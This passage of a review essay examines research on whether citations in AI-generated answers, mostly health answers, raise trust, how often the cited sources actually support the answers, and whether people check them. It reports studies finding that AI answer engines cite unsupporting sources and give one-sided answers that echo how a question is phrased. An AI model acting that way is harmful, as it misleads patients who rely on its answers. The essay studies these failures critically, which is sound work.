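Trust was lower for the answers people checked. Ding and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone partly means no longer monitoring them. On that view, the people who checked already had doubts. Checking could also have caused the doubts, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. However, after people checked a random link, their ratings of the next few answers did not fall. They may not have noticed that the address was unrelated to the question, or may not have held it against the chatbot.

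"Checking" a citation here meant only uncovering a web address, which is much less than reading the source. Of the people shown five citations, 59 out of 101 checked at least one, compared with 24 out of 96 of those shown a single citation. Some of this checking may have been accidental, since five numbers in a row are easier to move a mouse over by mistake.

Baier's idea also suggests how a citation could discourage people from checking an answer. Knowing that they could look up the source may reassure them, which gives them less reason to do so.

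### One bad link among several

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 adults in the United States. The researchers collected answers to nine questions, mostly about public affairs, from an early version of Google's AI Overviews and showed everyone the same answers. One group of 785 saw the answers with their references, and another of 814 saw them without. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The trust score was the average of these ratings, with bias reversed.

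References raised trust by 0.09 on a seven-point scale, and the effect was larger for people without a college degree. They also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend. In another group, colouring statements to show whether web content backed them or conflicted with them lowered trust by 0.16. Warnings may therefore affect people more than references do, at least in this format.

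Li and Aral tested bad references by altering three of the answers that each person in the reference group saw. In each, they replaced one reference with a broken link or, less often, a working link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are hallucinated or invalid.

That conclusion is broader than the test behind it. The researchers changed only one reference in each answer, and the rest still worked. The estimate for broken links is precise enough to suggest that they removed at most about half of the gain in trust. The estimate for irrelevant links is much less precise. Its plausible range runs from a loss of 0.14 points to a gain of 0.12, so irrelevant links might have cancelled the gain in trust completely. The experiment mainly shows that people overlook one bad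 link among several.

The reference group spent about six seconds longer on each page than the group without references and clicked a little more, so references didn't simply make people stop paying attention. But the extra time didn't help them notice the invalid links. All groups spent longest on the first page they saw, and even there an invalid link didn't significantly lower trust.

Two of the nine answers contained real errors, so they are the closest thing to a test of misplaced trust. One, about how governments fight inflation, recommended more public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the source's title revealed the mistake.

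The other was about how often adults need vaccines. According to the answer, a tetanus booster every ten years is recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. A 50-year-old who believed the answer might skip a booster. References made no significant difference to trust in this answer, or in one about whether universal healthcare would benefit Americans' health. That is mildly reassuring, but an effect as small as the average would be easy to miss on a single question.

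Google was already answering many health questions this way in late 2024. When Li and Aral ran real search queries through Google in seven countries that year, 51% of the health queries returned an AI-written answer.

### When only the better answer has sources

In both of these experiments, the citations didn't depend on how good the answer was. A citation would be a more useful signal if good answers had sources and poor ones didn't. Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested something close to this in *Trust Me on This*, with 21 crowd workers. The workers chose which of two answers to the same question they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the same pair with added information.

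The researchers had made one answer in each pair better on purpose. A language model wrote the better answer from relevant passages, and wrote the weaker one from memory or from passages that covered only part of the topic. The added information took three forms, with 100 comparisons for each:

- source attribution, a list of the passages behind the answer
- factual grounding, a link from each statement to its passage
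- information coverage, a note on whether the answer left out important aspects of the topic

People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 cases before seeing the added information and in 165 afterwards. The first figure is low partly because they could also rate the two answers as equally trustworthy. Their comments show that some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

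People switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 69 cases. Factual grounding, which links each statement to its passage, accounted for 27 of these switches, source attribution for 23 and information coverage for 19. The paper's introduction describes source attribution as having the strongest effect, but factual grounding did slightly better by this count. The differences are too small to rank the three with any confidence, particularly since six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. No group judged the same pair twice without new information, so some people may have switched because being asked again suggested that their first choice was wrong.

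More importantly, the display revealed which answer was weaker. In the source attribution version, the better answer appeared with its source passages, and the weaker one with a notice that it had "no traceable origin". Anyone who followed the notice chose correctly without needing to read the passages. One participant explained a choice by writing that "response A's quoted sources look authoritative". That rule worked well enough in this experiment, but it would fail with a system that attaches sources to good and poor answers alike. Sources also mattered less to participants when a question seemed subjective, such as which Marvel film is best.

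The results therefore support a display that states when an answer has no source. They don't show how people would choose between two cited answers when the citations for one don't support it.

### How often the source supports a medical answer

The best evidence on how often medical citations deserve trust comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams build systems for a shared task and outside judges assess the results. *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round on medical answers with citations. Five teams' systems answered 65 questions, 40 of them from members of the public who wrote to the US National Library of Medicine. For each sentence, the systems could cite up to three abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers.

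Judges gave each citation one of four labels. "Supports" meant that at least one sentence in the abstract agreed with the statement and none contradicted it. "Contradicts" meant that a sentence in the abstract disagreed with the statement. "Neutral" meant that the abstract was on the same topic but didn't settle the matter, and "not relevant" covered the rest. Two measures follow from these labels:

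- citation support rate = supporting citations ÷ all citations
- citation coverage = sentences with at least one supporting citation ÷ all sentences

The support rate matters to a reader who opens only one citation, while coverage matters to a reader who opens all of them. A system that adds three citations to every sentence can have high coverage but a mediocre support rate, because a sentence counts as covered if just one of its citations supports it.

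In most sets of answers from the systems, the judges found that over 90% of the answers at least partly answered the question. But the highest support rate was 80%, achieved with GPT-4o. The other systems used models from the same period or earlier, such as Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5.

*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) reports the next round, which used 30 new questions from the public. Experts fully judged 17 sets of answers, and a language model, Llama 3.3, also judged the citations. The table gives five examples, under the labels the teams used.

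| System | Citations that support the sentence (experts) | Citations that support the sentence (automatic) | Sentences with a supporting citation (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model, UAmsterdam team | 92% | 98% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1, dal team | 86% | 97% | 85% |
| Large Llama model, UAmsterdam team | 79% | 98% | 88% |
| "gpt5", hltcoe-rerank team | 70% | 94% | 75% |
| Small Llama model, uniud team | 23% | 41% | 31% |

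The median support rate was 69%, and between 1% and 7% of citations contradicted the sentence. Small Llama models had both the highest and the lowest rates, so the search step and the instructions probably mattered more than the choice of model. In the system with the highest rate, however, about a quarter of sentences had no supporting citation. That may be safer than citing a source that doesn't support the sentence, because a reader who sees no citation won't assume that a source backs it.

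The automatic judge was more lenient than the experts on all 17 sets of answers. Its median support rate was 94%, compared with the experts' 69%. A claim that a medical system gets well over 90% of its citations right is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who judged them.

People also find it hard to judge whether a passage supports a statement. In *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025) released the judgments on 30 machine-written answers to each of 40 questions from the 2024 set. At least three clinicians labelled each citation, and the majority label was used. On average, 82% of the clinicians chose the majority label when it was "supports", but only 60% did when it was "neutral". The sentence about Saint Anthony in the experiment by González and colleagues was also neutral, and crowd workers often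 took it as confirmation. If clinicians find it difficult to recognise such passages, patients are unlikely to do better.

Wu and colleagues found that 30% of GPT-4o's medical statements were unsupported. GPT-4o was one of seven models in their study, which used 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article on an earlier version of the study, also gives 30% for GPT-4 with retrieval. A language model did most of the judging, but in the earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), its verdicts on whether a source was relevant agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

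Nearly half of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one unsupported statement. If 30% of statements were unsupported and spread at random, only about a third of responses with three statements would be fully supported (0.7³ = 0.34), and even fewer of the longer ones. Just over half of all responses were fully supported, so the unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain responses. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has some reason to doubt the others in the same answer.

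A reference can also be hard to verify, regardless of whether it supports the answer. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested models on exam questions for specialists in training and found that about 62% of GPT-5.0's references to journal articles were fully verifiable, compared with 36% of its references to books.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 2025 system labelled "gpt5" all fell short about 30% of the time. These similar rates may be a coincidence, because the studies used different questions, and TREC counted citations while Wu and colleagues counted statements. Today's leading models are newer than all three and may cite better. The rates also don't measure the quality of the evidence, which was poor in the magnesium example.

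### From an unread citation to a wrong belief

Citations may cause over-trust because they make an answer look supported, which raises people's trust in it. Most people don't open the source, so a bad citation raises their trust about as much as a good one. In medicine, many citations don't support the answer, so some of the added trust goes to unsupported statements, some of which are wrong.

The first two steps are reasonably well supported, though the effect on trust is small and was measured mostly on questions unrelated to health. The last step is weaker, because an unsupported statement isn't necessarily wrong. In the 2025 round of TREC, the judges found all 30 answers from the "gpt5" system acceptable even though about 30% of its citations failed. "Acceptable" is a lenient standard, and the judges marked about 2% of the system's sentences as potentially harmful. Still, most such answers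 that people trust because of a bad citation are probably roughly right.

The argument also assumes that people who trust an answer more will accept it more often. But in both Kim and colleagues' test of links and the test of PaperTrail, people's ratings and behaviour did not change together.

It is possible to work out how much an unread citation should affect a reader's confidence. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is right once the reader has seen that it has a citation:

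odds after seeing the citation = odds before × P(citation | right) ÷ P(citation | wrong)

A citation is evidence that an answer is right only if the system cites sources more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If it cites a source for almost everything, the two rates are nearly equal, and a citation barely changes the odds that the answer is right. The small models tested by Abbas and colleagues came close to this, since most of them attached citations even to claims drawn from training. With a system like that, the presence of a citation shouldn't make a reader more confident in the answer.

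Readers who read the source, rather than only seeing the citation, learn whether it supports the answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system is right 90% of the time, and that its sources support 75% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A reader who finds that the source supports the answer should then be about 94% sure that the answer is right, and one who finds that it doesn't should be about 79% sure.

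In this example, a bad citation is a reason for caution but not proof of an error. A reader who rejected every answer with a bad citation would reject a right answer about four times out of five. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues found that in practice, unhelpful passages mainly made people doubt right answers. Still, a 79% chance of being right is far too low for a question about a child's dose.

Citations can also mislead when each one supports the answer. In 2025 TREC also asked systems to find papers that contradicted a given statement. Gupta and colleagues report that in the best result from the expert evaluation, only about 8% of the papers the system offered as contradictory were. A reader who sees three supporting citations may conclude that the research agrees, but the system may have failed to find the papers that disagree, such as the less favourable reviews of spinal manipulation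 for headaches.

### What other people's checking achieves

Defenders of citations can reply that not everyone has to check them. If a few users, auditors and journalists follow the links, they can find errors that would otherwise stay hidden, and companies can then fix them. For example, Li and Aral found the wrong age range in the vaccine answer by comparing it with the source it cited. Wu and colleagues could audit tens of thousands of statements only because the models named their sources. When Google's AI advised people in 2024 to put glue on pizza, the advice came from sarcastic content on the internet. Such a mistake is much easier to explain in public when somebody can trace the text.

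Checking citations takes skill and time. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) studied 21 people who had a doctorate, were working towards one, or had comparable expertise. Each used one of three answer engines (You.com's chatbot, Perplexity or Bing Copilot), which search the web and write an answer with citations. The participants asked questions from their own field, compared the results with an ordinary Google search, and described their reactions as they followed links.

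The experts typically needed five to ten minutes per question, including the Google search and the time spent talking, so checking alone would be quicker. But they could recognise a mistake in their own subject. A patient would have to do the same work without that knowledge, possibly while in pain or worried about a relative.

Venkit and colleagues identified 16 limitations of answer engines from the sessions. They scored the three engines automatically on 303 questions and found frequent invented content and inaccurate citations. On debate questions, 50% to 80% of the answers were one-sided and tended to agree with the way the question was phrased. A patient who asks why magnesium is good for cramps might get a list of sources in favour of magnesium, although the study didn't test health questions of this kind.

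Audits like these only indirectly help people who never check citations. They can push companies to improve and give the public a rough idea of how often citations fail. But a patient can't use them to determine whether the answer on the screen is one of the failures, particularly since the system may have written it for that patient alone, where no auditor will ever see it. The reply is a good argument for making systems disclose their sources, but it doesn't show that a numbered citation beside each sentence helps a reader who won't open it.

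A system could instead check each citation and warn the reader when the source doesn't support the sentence. The experiment by Łajewska and Balog and the coloured statements in Li and Aral's experiment suggest that people notice such warnings. But the check has to be accurate. If the automatic judge from TREC 2025 had labelled the "gpt5" system's citations, it would have approved about 94 out of every 100, including at least 24 that the experts did not consider supporting.

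## What do people do with the sources when the question is about health?

Most people don't open the sources. In a small 2025 experiment with health answers, only three of the eight participants opened the links regularly. In a month of ordinary Google searches on all topics, people clicked on a source cited in an AI summary about once for every hundred summaries they saw. People who do open sources tend to give better answers, but they may simply be more careful. None of these studies compared how people judged the same right and wrong health answers with and without a source, so we don't know from them how many errors the sources helped people catch.

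### Eight interns and eight layouts

In *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?* (2025), Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta looked for a screen layout that would get people to open the evidence behind a health answer. They work at the US National Library of Medicine, and two of them also worked on the TREC evaluations of medical citations. They wanted to study people aged 18 to 34 because a national survey had found that age group particularly vulnerable to health misinformation on social media. Their participants were eight summer interns, ranging from new college students to graduates.

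Each intern worked through eight scenarios, one of which was about a painful elbow. The screen showed an answer, links to health websites for patients, pop-ups with the scientific papers behind those websites, and some pictures. The layout varied in three ways, which made eight layouts. The links came after the whole answer or after each sentence, they were plain text or had icons, and the pictures ran across the screen or down it. The researchers assigned the layouts with a Latin square, a grid in which every intern sees each scenario once and each layout once, and every scenario appears once in each layout. This prevents a hard scenario from lowering the results for just one layout.

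After reading, the intern chose what to do from a list. For the elbow, the choices were to rest it and take more painkillers, or to ask a doctor for general advice, a steroid injection, experimental treatments such as acupuncture, or a referral to a surgeon. Strict scoring gave one point for the best choice and none for any other. Lenient scoring gave two points for the best choice and one for the second-best.

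The layout had no significant effect on decisions under either method (p = 0.21 and p = 0.42). Only the scenario had a significant effect. But with eight interns, each layout appeared only eight times, so the study could have detected only a very large effect.

In a discussion afterwards, the interns preferred to see the whole answer first, with plain links below it. The least popular layout put links after every sentence, as many current systems do. This makes it easier to find the source for a particular claim but interrupts the reading.

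### Did the interns who checked decide better?

Gayen and colleagues conclude that users who followed the links made better health decisions. They published each intern's results, so readers can check this conclusion.

| Intern | Health literacy (out of 100) | Link clicks | Papers opened | Minutes spent | Best choices (out of 8) | Lenient score (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 9 | 3 | 49 | 5 | 13 |
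| 2 | 33 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 44 | 19 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 67 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 78 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 72 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 56 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 78 | 67 | 21 | 40 | 5 | 13 |

Interns 1, 2 and 8 opened links for at least half of the scenarios, and they shared the top score under both methods. If checking were unrelated to scores, the chance of those three taking the top three places would be 1 in 56. This is some support for the claim, although the regular checkers could be identified only after the clicks were recorded. Only interns 2 and 8 opened the scientific papers often.

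The number of clicks is a much poorer guide to an intern's score. Intern 3 made 20 clicks, more than intern 1, but had the lowest strict score and tied for the lowest lenient score. Nineteen of those clicks were on links in a single scenario, which intern 3 answered correctly. Intern 5 clicked once, spent about five minutes on the whole task and scored one point below the highest lenient score. The correlation between clicks (including scrolling through pictures) and lenient score is about 0.48, which could easily be due to chance with only eight interns.

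The scenario-by-scenario records also cast doubt on whether reading the sources produced the better decisions. The three regular checkers made the best choice in nine of the 16 scenarios where they opened a link, and in six of the eight where they didn't. We would expect the opposite pattern if reading the sources had helped. The numbers are tiny and the scenarios differed in difficulty, so this doesn't show that links did harm. A simpler explanation for the better decisions is that some interns took more care over everything, including checking the links.

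Trust probably played a part too. In the exit survey, the three interns who followed the links were the only ones who said they didn't trust the answers. Health literacy, measured by a test of how well people interpret medical data, doesn't explain the result, since intern 2 had the lowest score and still tied for the best decisions.

None of this tests whether people can detect errors, because the researchers composed the answers from reliable sources and included no deliberately wrong ones. They describe an "alarming tendency" among the interns to accept the displayed answer blindly, but accepting a sound answer isn't a mistake. A more worrying result is that the interns made the best choice in only 31 of 64 cases with a sound answer in front of them. In two scenarios no intern did, not even intern 8, who clicked ten links and opened five papers for one of them. The interns seem to have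 had difficulty applying the information to the person in the scenario, which is closer to the third check described earlier than to the first.

Seven of the eight interns also said it made no difference to them whether a person or a machine had produced the answer. Gayen and colleagues infer that the system itself has to make sure its answers are right, because most users won't check them. That seems sensible, though eight interns are too few to establish what most users do.

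### A wrong answer above the search results

The experiment by Bink and colleagues, which used a misleading AI overview and a coaching chatbot, did include wrong answers. Each of the 261 participants got one question: whether traction helps low back pain, whether antioxidants help female subfertility, or whether melatonin helps jet lag. The correct answers, taken from Cochrane reviews of the medical evidence, were no, no and yes.

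Everyone could search freely and open the results. The overview gave the wrong answer when people asked it the study question. The table compares the two groups that had the overview with the group that saw only search results.

| Group | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result | Pages opened per person (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 65.9% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| Wrong overview | 43.2% | 64.2% | 1.2 |
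| Wrong overview and chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% | 0.7 |

Adding the incorrect overview lowered the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points, which was statistically significant. People who saw it were about as confident (5.27 out of 7) as those who saw no overview (5.33). Because no group saw a correct overview, we can't tell whether people could distinguish correct overviews from incorrect ones.

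In the experiment's main test, the number of pages people viewed did not differ significantly between the groups. But the published averages (2.00, 1.88 and 1.62) include only the 166 people who opened at least one page. When people who opened none are included, as in the table, those with the wrong overview opened about 30% fewer pages than those with search results alone. A separate test showed that the share of people who opened any page differed between the groups. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the overview probably caused much of the drop in pages opened.

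People who opened a result answered correctly 62% of the time, compared with 40% for people who didn't. The group without the overview both opened more pages and answered better, but that would explain only about four of the 22 points. The rest could come from what people read or, as with the interns, from careful people being more likely to open something.

People can also open results without testing an answer, because they tend to choose results that support the treatment. Among the short extracts under the search results, those with only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those with only a "no". Of the first clicks on either kind, 97% went to a "yes", far more than that two-to-one ratio would explain. This habit helps when the treatment works, but when it doesn't, a patient who opens only "yes" pages could feel well informed and still get the wrong answer. People were right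 89% of the time about melatonin, the one treatment that does work, compared with 42% for antioxidants and 33% for traction.

### Three minutes with a chatbot

The chatbot was meant to slow people down so that they would look at the evidence. It asked them questions, such as how they would judge a source, instead of giving an answer. Designers call a deliberate obstacle like this "friction".

Of the 92 people in this group, 89 used the chatbot, almost all of them before searching, and they spent an average of about three minutes on it. Some described sensible habits, such as looking up the source itself or comparing several sites. One wrongly treated a website's secure connection as a sign that its content was trustworthy.

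But participants had limited time. The researchers estimated that the whole study would take seven minutes and paid participants £1. Those who spent three of those minutes discussing how to check sources were less likely to check any, and more than half of them opened no page. Many had wanted an answer. One complained that the chatbot "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Another said it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking", which is what the researchers had hoped for.

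The chatbot group did nine points better than the group with only the wrong overview, but that difference could be due to chance. It did about 14 points worse than the people who saw only search results, so Bink and colleagues are too generous in saying that its performance matched theirs. The 14-point difference failed to reach significance (p = 0.043) only because the researchers had set a strict threshold of 0.0125 to allow for testing four hypotheses. The coaching may have helped somewhat, but it doesn't seem to have undone the effect of the wrong overview.

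The chatbot couldn't see what people had searched for or which pages they had found, so it could give only general advice. Participants asked for links to more information and for ratings of how trustworthy a site is. A step that slows people down might work better if it showed them the evidence itself, such as a passage they see before they can accept the answer.

### When the search engine shows the passage itself

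Before AI overviews, Google often displayed a featured snippet, a short passage copied from a web page and placed above the other results. Of the displays most people have used, this is probably the closest to the Basque team's screen, because it shows both the passage and its source without a click.

Bink and colleagues drew on two experiments with featured snippets that members of the team ran in 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 experiment, on how people judge the credibility of medical information, people gave fewer correct answers when the snippet was wrong. In the 2023 experiment, on attitudes, people tended to adopt the view in the snippet without questioning it. Wrong AI overviews also led to fewer correct answers in the 2026 experiment, although a language model wrote them instead of copying them from a page.

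The snippet results show a problem with pages that are wrong. A wrong snippet usually comes from a page that makes the wrong claim, so, as with the magnesium paragraph, nothing in it refutes the answer. The results don't show that displaying the source passage is useless for health questions, because a reader can sometimes use the passage to catch copying errors.

### Health answers with no source at all

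Knowing how people react to health answers without sources helps in judging what a source adds. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and the rest as low.

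In the main experiment, 96 people without medical training each read ten questions with one answer apiece. They didn't know whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People judged 95% of the better AI answers valid, and 87% of the worse ones. They saw only the answers, and could barely tell the two kinds apart. They also said they were about equally likely to look for more information after either kind.

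The true rate at which people accepted wrong answers could be lower than 87%. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians may also have rated the AI answers too harshly. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know rated the two about equally. The doctors' answers weren't a demanding comparison either, since some were hurried and full of typing errors. The paper's claim that people trust low-accuracy AI answers as much as a doctor's therefore rests partly on a debatable measure of accuracy.

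In another experiment, which came closer to testing provenance, researchers told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. The "doctor" label made people trust the high-accuracy AI answers more but had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. A significant result for one kind of answer and not the other doesn't prove that the label affected them differently, so the experiment doesn't show that people gave the label weight only when the answer deserved it.

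GPT-3 is an old model, and participants imagined they were patients rather than asking about their own health. More importantly, no group saw the same answers with their sources, so the figures show how much room for improvement there is, but not whether source passages would help.

### What people click at home

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed how 900 US adults browsed in ordinary life, outside an experiment, during March 2025. The adults, who had agreed to install tracking software, visited Google search pages 91,121 times that month, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

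People in the panel clicked on a source cited in an overview on about 1% of the visits where an overview appeared, or roughly 160 clicks in a month across the whole panel. They also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was an overview (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and were more likely to end their browsing session (26% compared with 16%).

These figures cover every topic, with no separate count for health. Someone worried about a lump may well check more than someone looking up an actor's age. But health questions also seem to produce overviews more often than most. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of baby care and pregnancy searches that found overviews on 84% of results pages.

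The 1% is also approximate. The researchers collected the search pages again in April, when the overviews might have changed, and matched them to the next page each person had visited. They checked only the first three cited sources, so they would not have counted a click on a fourth as a click on the overview. On a phone, a user may have to expand the overview to see any sources. Even with these limitations, the true figure is probably small.

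Browsing records alone can't show that overviews cause people to click less, because overviews appear more often for certain kinds of question. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. The experiment by Bink and colleagues makes a causal explanation more believable, because people randomly assigned to see an overview opened pages less often. In that experiment, 64% of people opened a result below the overview, far above the 8% in the browsing records. But the 64% is a share of people doing a paid task, while the 8% is a share of page visits, many of them presumably trivial.

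People who don't click on a source may still have used the evidence. *SearchLog*, a 2026 paper on software for recording searches, points out that people can read and use information on the results page without visiting another site, so click records miss part of what they do. One participant in the experiment on overviews said they could see what most websites claimed without clicking. If a system shows the source passage next to the answer, researchers would need to track where people look, which Gayen and colleagues hope to do in future work.

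### What people say they do

Researchers can use surveys to ask about health directly, but the results depend on people's memory and honesty. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, 12 (19%) said they had cross-checked its answers. Of the 291 who had used a search engine, 144 (49%) said they had cross-checked what they found.

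There were only 63 chatbot users, so the true rate among people like these could plausibly be between about 11% and 30%. They had also used chatbots relatively often for diet and fitness, and people may not feel the need to verify a stretching routine. A search engine returns a page of competing links, which makes comparing sources almost automatic.

Yun and Bickmore interpret the results as caution towards chatbots, because people were also less likely to follow a chatbot's advice (48%, against 63% for search engines). Caution fits the lower rate of following advice but not the lower rate of checking. Perhaps people who didn't plan to act on an answer had no reason to check it. The survey doesn't show whether the people who followed the advice had checked it.

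Those who checked a chatbot's answer mostly described searching Google or visiting a reputable medical website. Nobody in the published list mentioned opening a source that the chatbot had cited. Checking elsewhere may be the better habit, since readers can learn from an independent website that a cited source is wrong or out of date, which they usually can't learn from the source itself. A count of clicks on citations would miss much of this checking.

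Other surveys give very different figures. In Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026), nine in ten people who had used AI for medical information said they took steps to check it. Merck Manuals publishes medical reference works, so it has an interest in people checking, and "take steps" could mean almost anything. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports a survey by Rock Health, a health technology investor, in which 81% of users took some action after a chatbot's answer. Of those, 42% searched for more information to verify the answer, which would be about a third of all users.

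The same behaviour can't be both rare and nearly universal, so the questions must be measuring different things. A person who once looked up a chatbot's claim can truthfully say that they check, even if they accepted the next fifty answers without checking. People may also say they check because it is the respectable answer. Survey researchers would learn more by asking people exactly what they did with the most recent answer they received.

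Larger polls measure how many people use AI for health information better than they measure whether people check the answers. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for this purpose in the past year. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 34% ever do so, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all of these users find the information helpful. In NORC's *AI Changing How Americans Access Health Information*, about a quarter of adults had used AI this way. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found the biggest increases among people aged 45 and over and first-time users. The interns and online workers in the experiments may not closely resemble these new users.

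In another KFF poll (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, 56% felt confident they could tell whether health information from AI was true, though only 14% were very confident. In its summary, KFF suggests that this confidence may be why few social media and AI users verify information. This is plausible, but KFF asked only social media users how often they verified what they found, so the poll has no figure for how often AI users check.

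### Asking a professional instead

A patient can also check an answer by asking a doctor or pharmacist, who may know things about the patient that no source passage contains. In KFF's poll from February and March 2026, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health didn't follow up with a professional, and neither did 58% of those who had asked about their mental health. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that more than half of recent users turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor.

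People who don't follow up with a professional aren't necessarily relying too much on AI. Somebody who asks how long a cold lasts doesn't need an appointment, and the polls don't record whether the answers were right. But some people turn to AI because they can't easily see a professional. About one in five users in the KFF poll gave the cost of care as a major reason, and a similar share said they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. NORC found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. People without that access have the most to gain from a source they can check, but if it doesn't mention a condition they have, such as kidney disease, they may have nobody to ask.

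## Can readers tell from a passage whether the medical evidence is sound?

Readers usually can't tell, because most of what makes medical evidence strong or weak lies outside the passage. Researchers have built displays that simplify medical papers, put journal evidence beside web pages, or gather twenty studies for one answer. People mostly found these displays helpful, but the researchers didn't measure whether the displays made people better at telling sound evidence from unsound. Doctors have the training to judge a study, but most of those interviewed in 2026 said they opened the sources only when an answer surprised them.

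### A faithful quotation from a weak study

Suppose a patient asks whether a supplement shrinks tumours, and the system shows the sentence "Treatment reduced tumour volume by 40%" with its answer. That sentence would support the answer equally well whether the study had 4,000 patients or 12 mice, and the word "mice" might appear only in the sentence before. The sentence would also read the same if the journal later retracted the paper (withdrew it for serious errors or fraud). Even if the study was good, the sentence would not show whether it was the only one of five to find a benefit.

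These are all failures of evidence quality, the second of the three checks. Research on citations has mostly dealt with the first check, support. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) points out that the usual methods for evaluating citations test whether the source backs the answer but not whether it suits the question. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines whether each clinical claim comes with a quotation, whether the model copied it correctly, and whether it is enough to back the claim. A quotation from a mouse study could pass all of these tests if neither the quotation nor the claim mentioned the species.

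Some weak sources are easy to recognise. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, notes that the overviews often use anonymous forum comments as evidence. A reader who opens the link can see that the source is a forum comment. A weak study in a medical journal is harder to spot because it looks much like a strong one.

### Ginkgo for ringing in the ears

Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval*, give a real example of papers that disagree. Their system answered yes-or-no health questions using 20.6 million PubMed abstracts. It retrieved the abstracts that best matched the question, used a language model to classify each one as supporting or refuting a "yes", and gave the majority answer.

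One question was whether ginkgo biloba, a plant extract, can relieve tinnitus, a ringing in the ears. According to the medical practitioners who compiled the questions, it can't. But the top abstract, from 1998, described ginkgo as "used to alleviate" several problems, including poor memory, dizziness and tinnitus, and mentioned pharmacological studies of ginkgo's therapeutic effect. The model concluded from this abstract that ginkgo can relieve tinnitus.

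A person with tinnitus who saw this passage under the answer "yes" would probably believe the answer, because the passage names the remedy and the complaint and refers to studies. Only a very careful reader would notice that "used to alleviate" describes why people take ginkgo, not whether it works.

Another abstract, from 2018, would lead the same person to the opposite conclusion. It reports on three systematic reviews covering four randomised trials, and concludes that ginkgo "probably does not decrease the severity of tinnitus". This passage is better evidence, and readers can find some of the reasons in it. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the people who take ginkgo and those who don't should be similar in other ways.

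Someone shown both passages would learn that the papers disagree, but would still have to decide which to believe. Choosing the later paper gives the right answer here, though its date isn't the main reason to prefer it. If a small, poorly run study had found a benefit in 2025, a reader who always trusted the newest paper would go back to believing that ginkgo helps.

Papers can also seem to disagree when they are about different things. Another question was whether doctors should use dexamethasone, a steroid, to treat bleeding within the brain. The correct answer was no, but the model gave the top three abstracts three different verdicts:

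- A small trial found no clear benefit and reported many serious adverse events. The model counted this as a no.
- A review of steroids for bleeding in and around the brain found no evidence of benefit or harm, but too little data to rule out either. The model counted this as not enough information.
- A study of brain abscesses, which are pockets of infection, found no link between dexamethasone and increased mortality. The model counted this as a yes.

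The brain abscess study is not relevant to the question because its patients had a different disease, but a reader shown only that passage would see the right drug, the right organ and a reassuring result. The other two papers are largely compatible, because a small trial without a clear benefit is one reason a review might find too little evidence. A reader who knew only that the studies were split would misunderstand the research.

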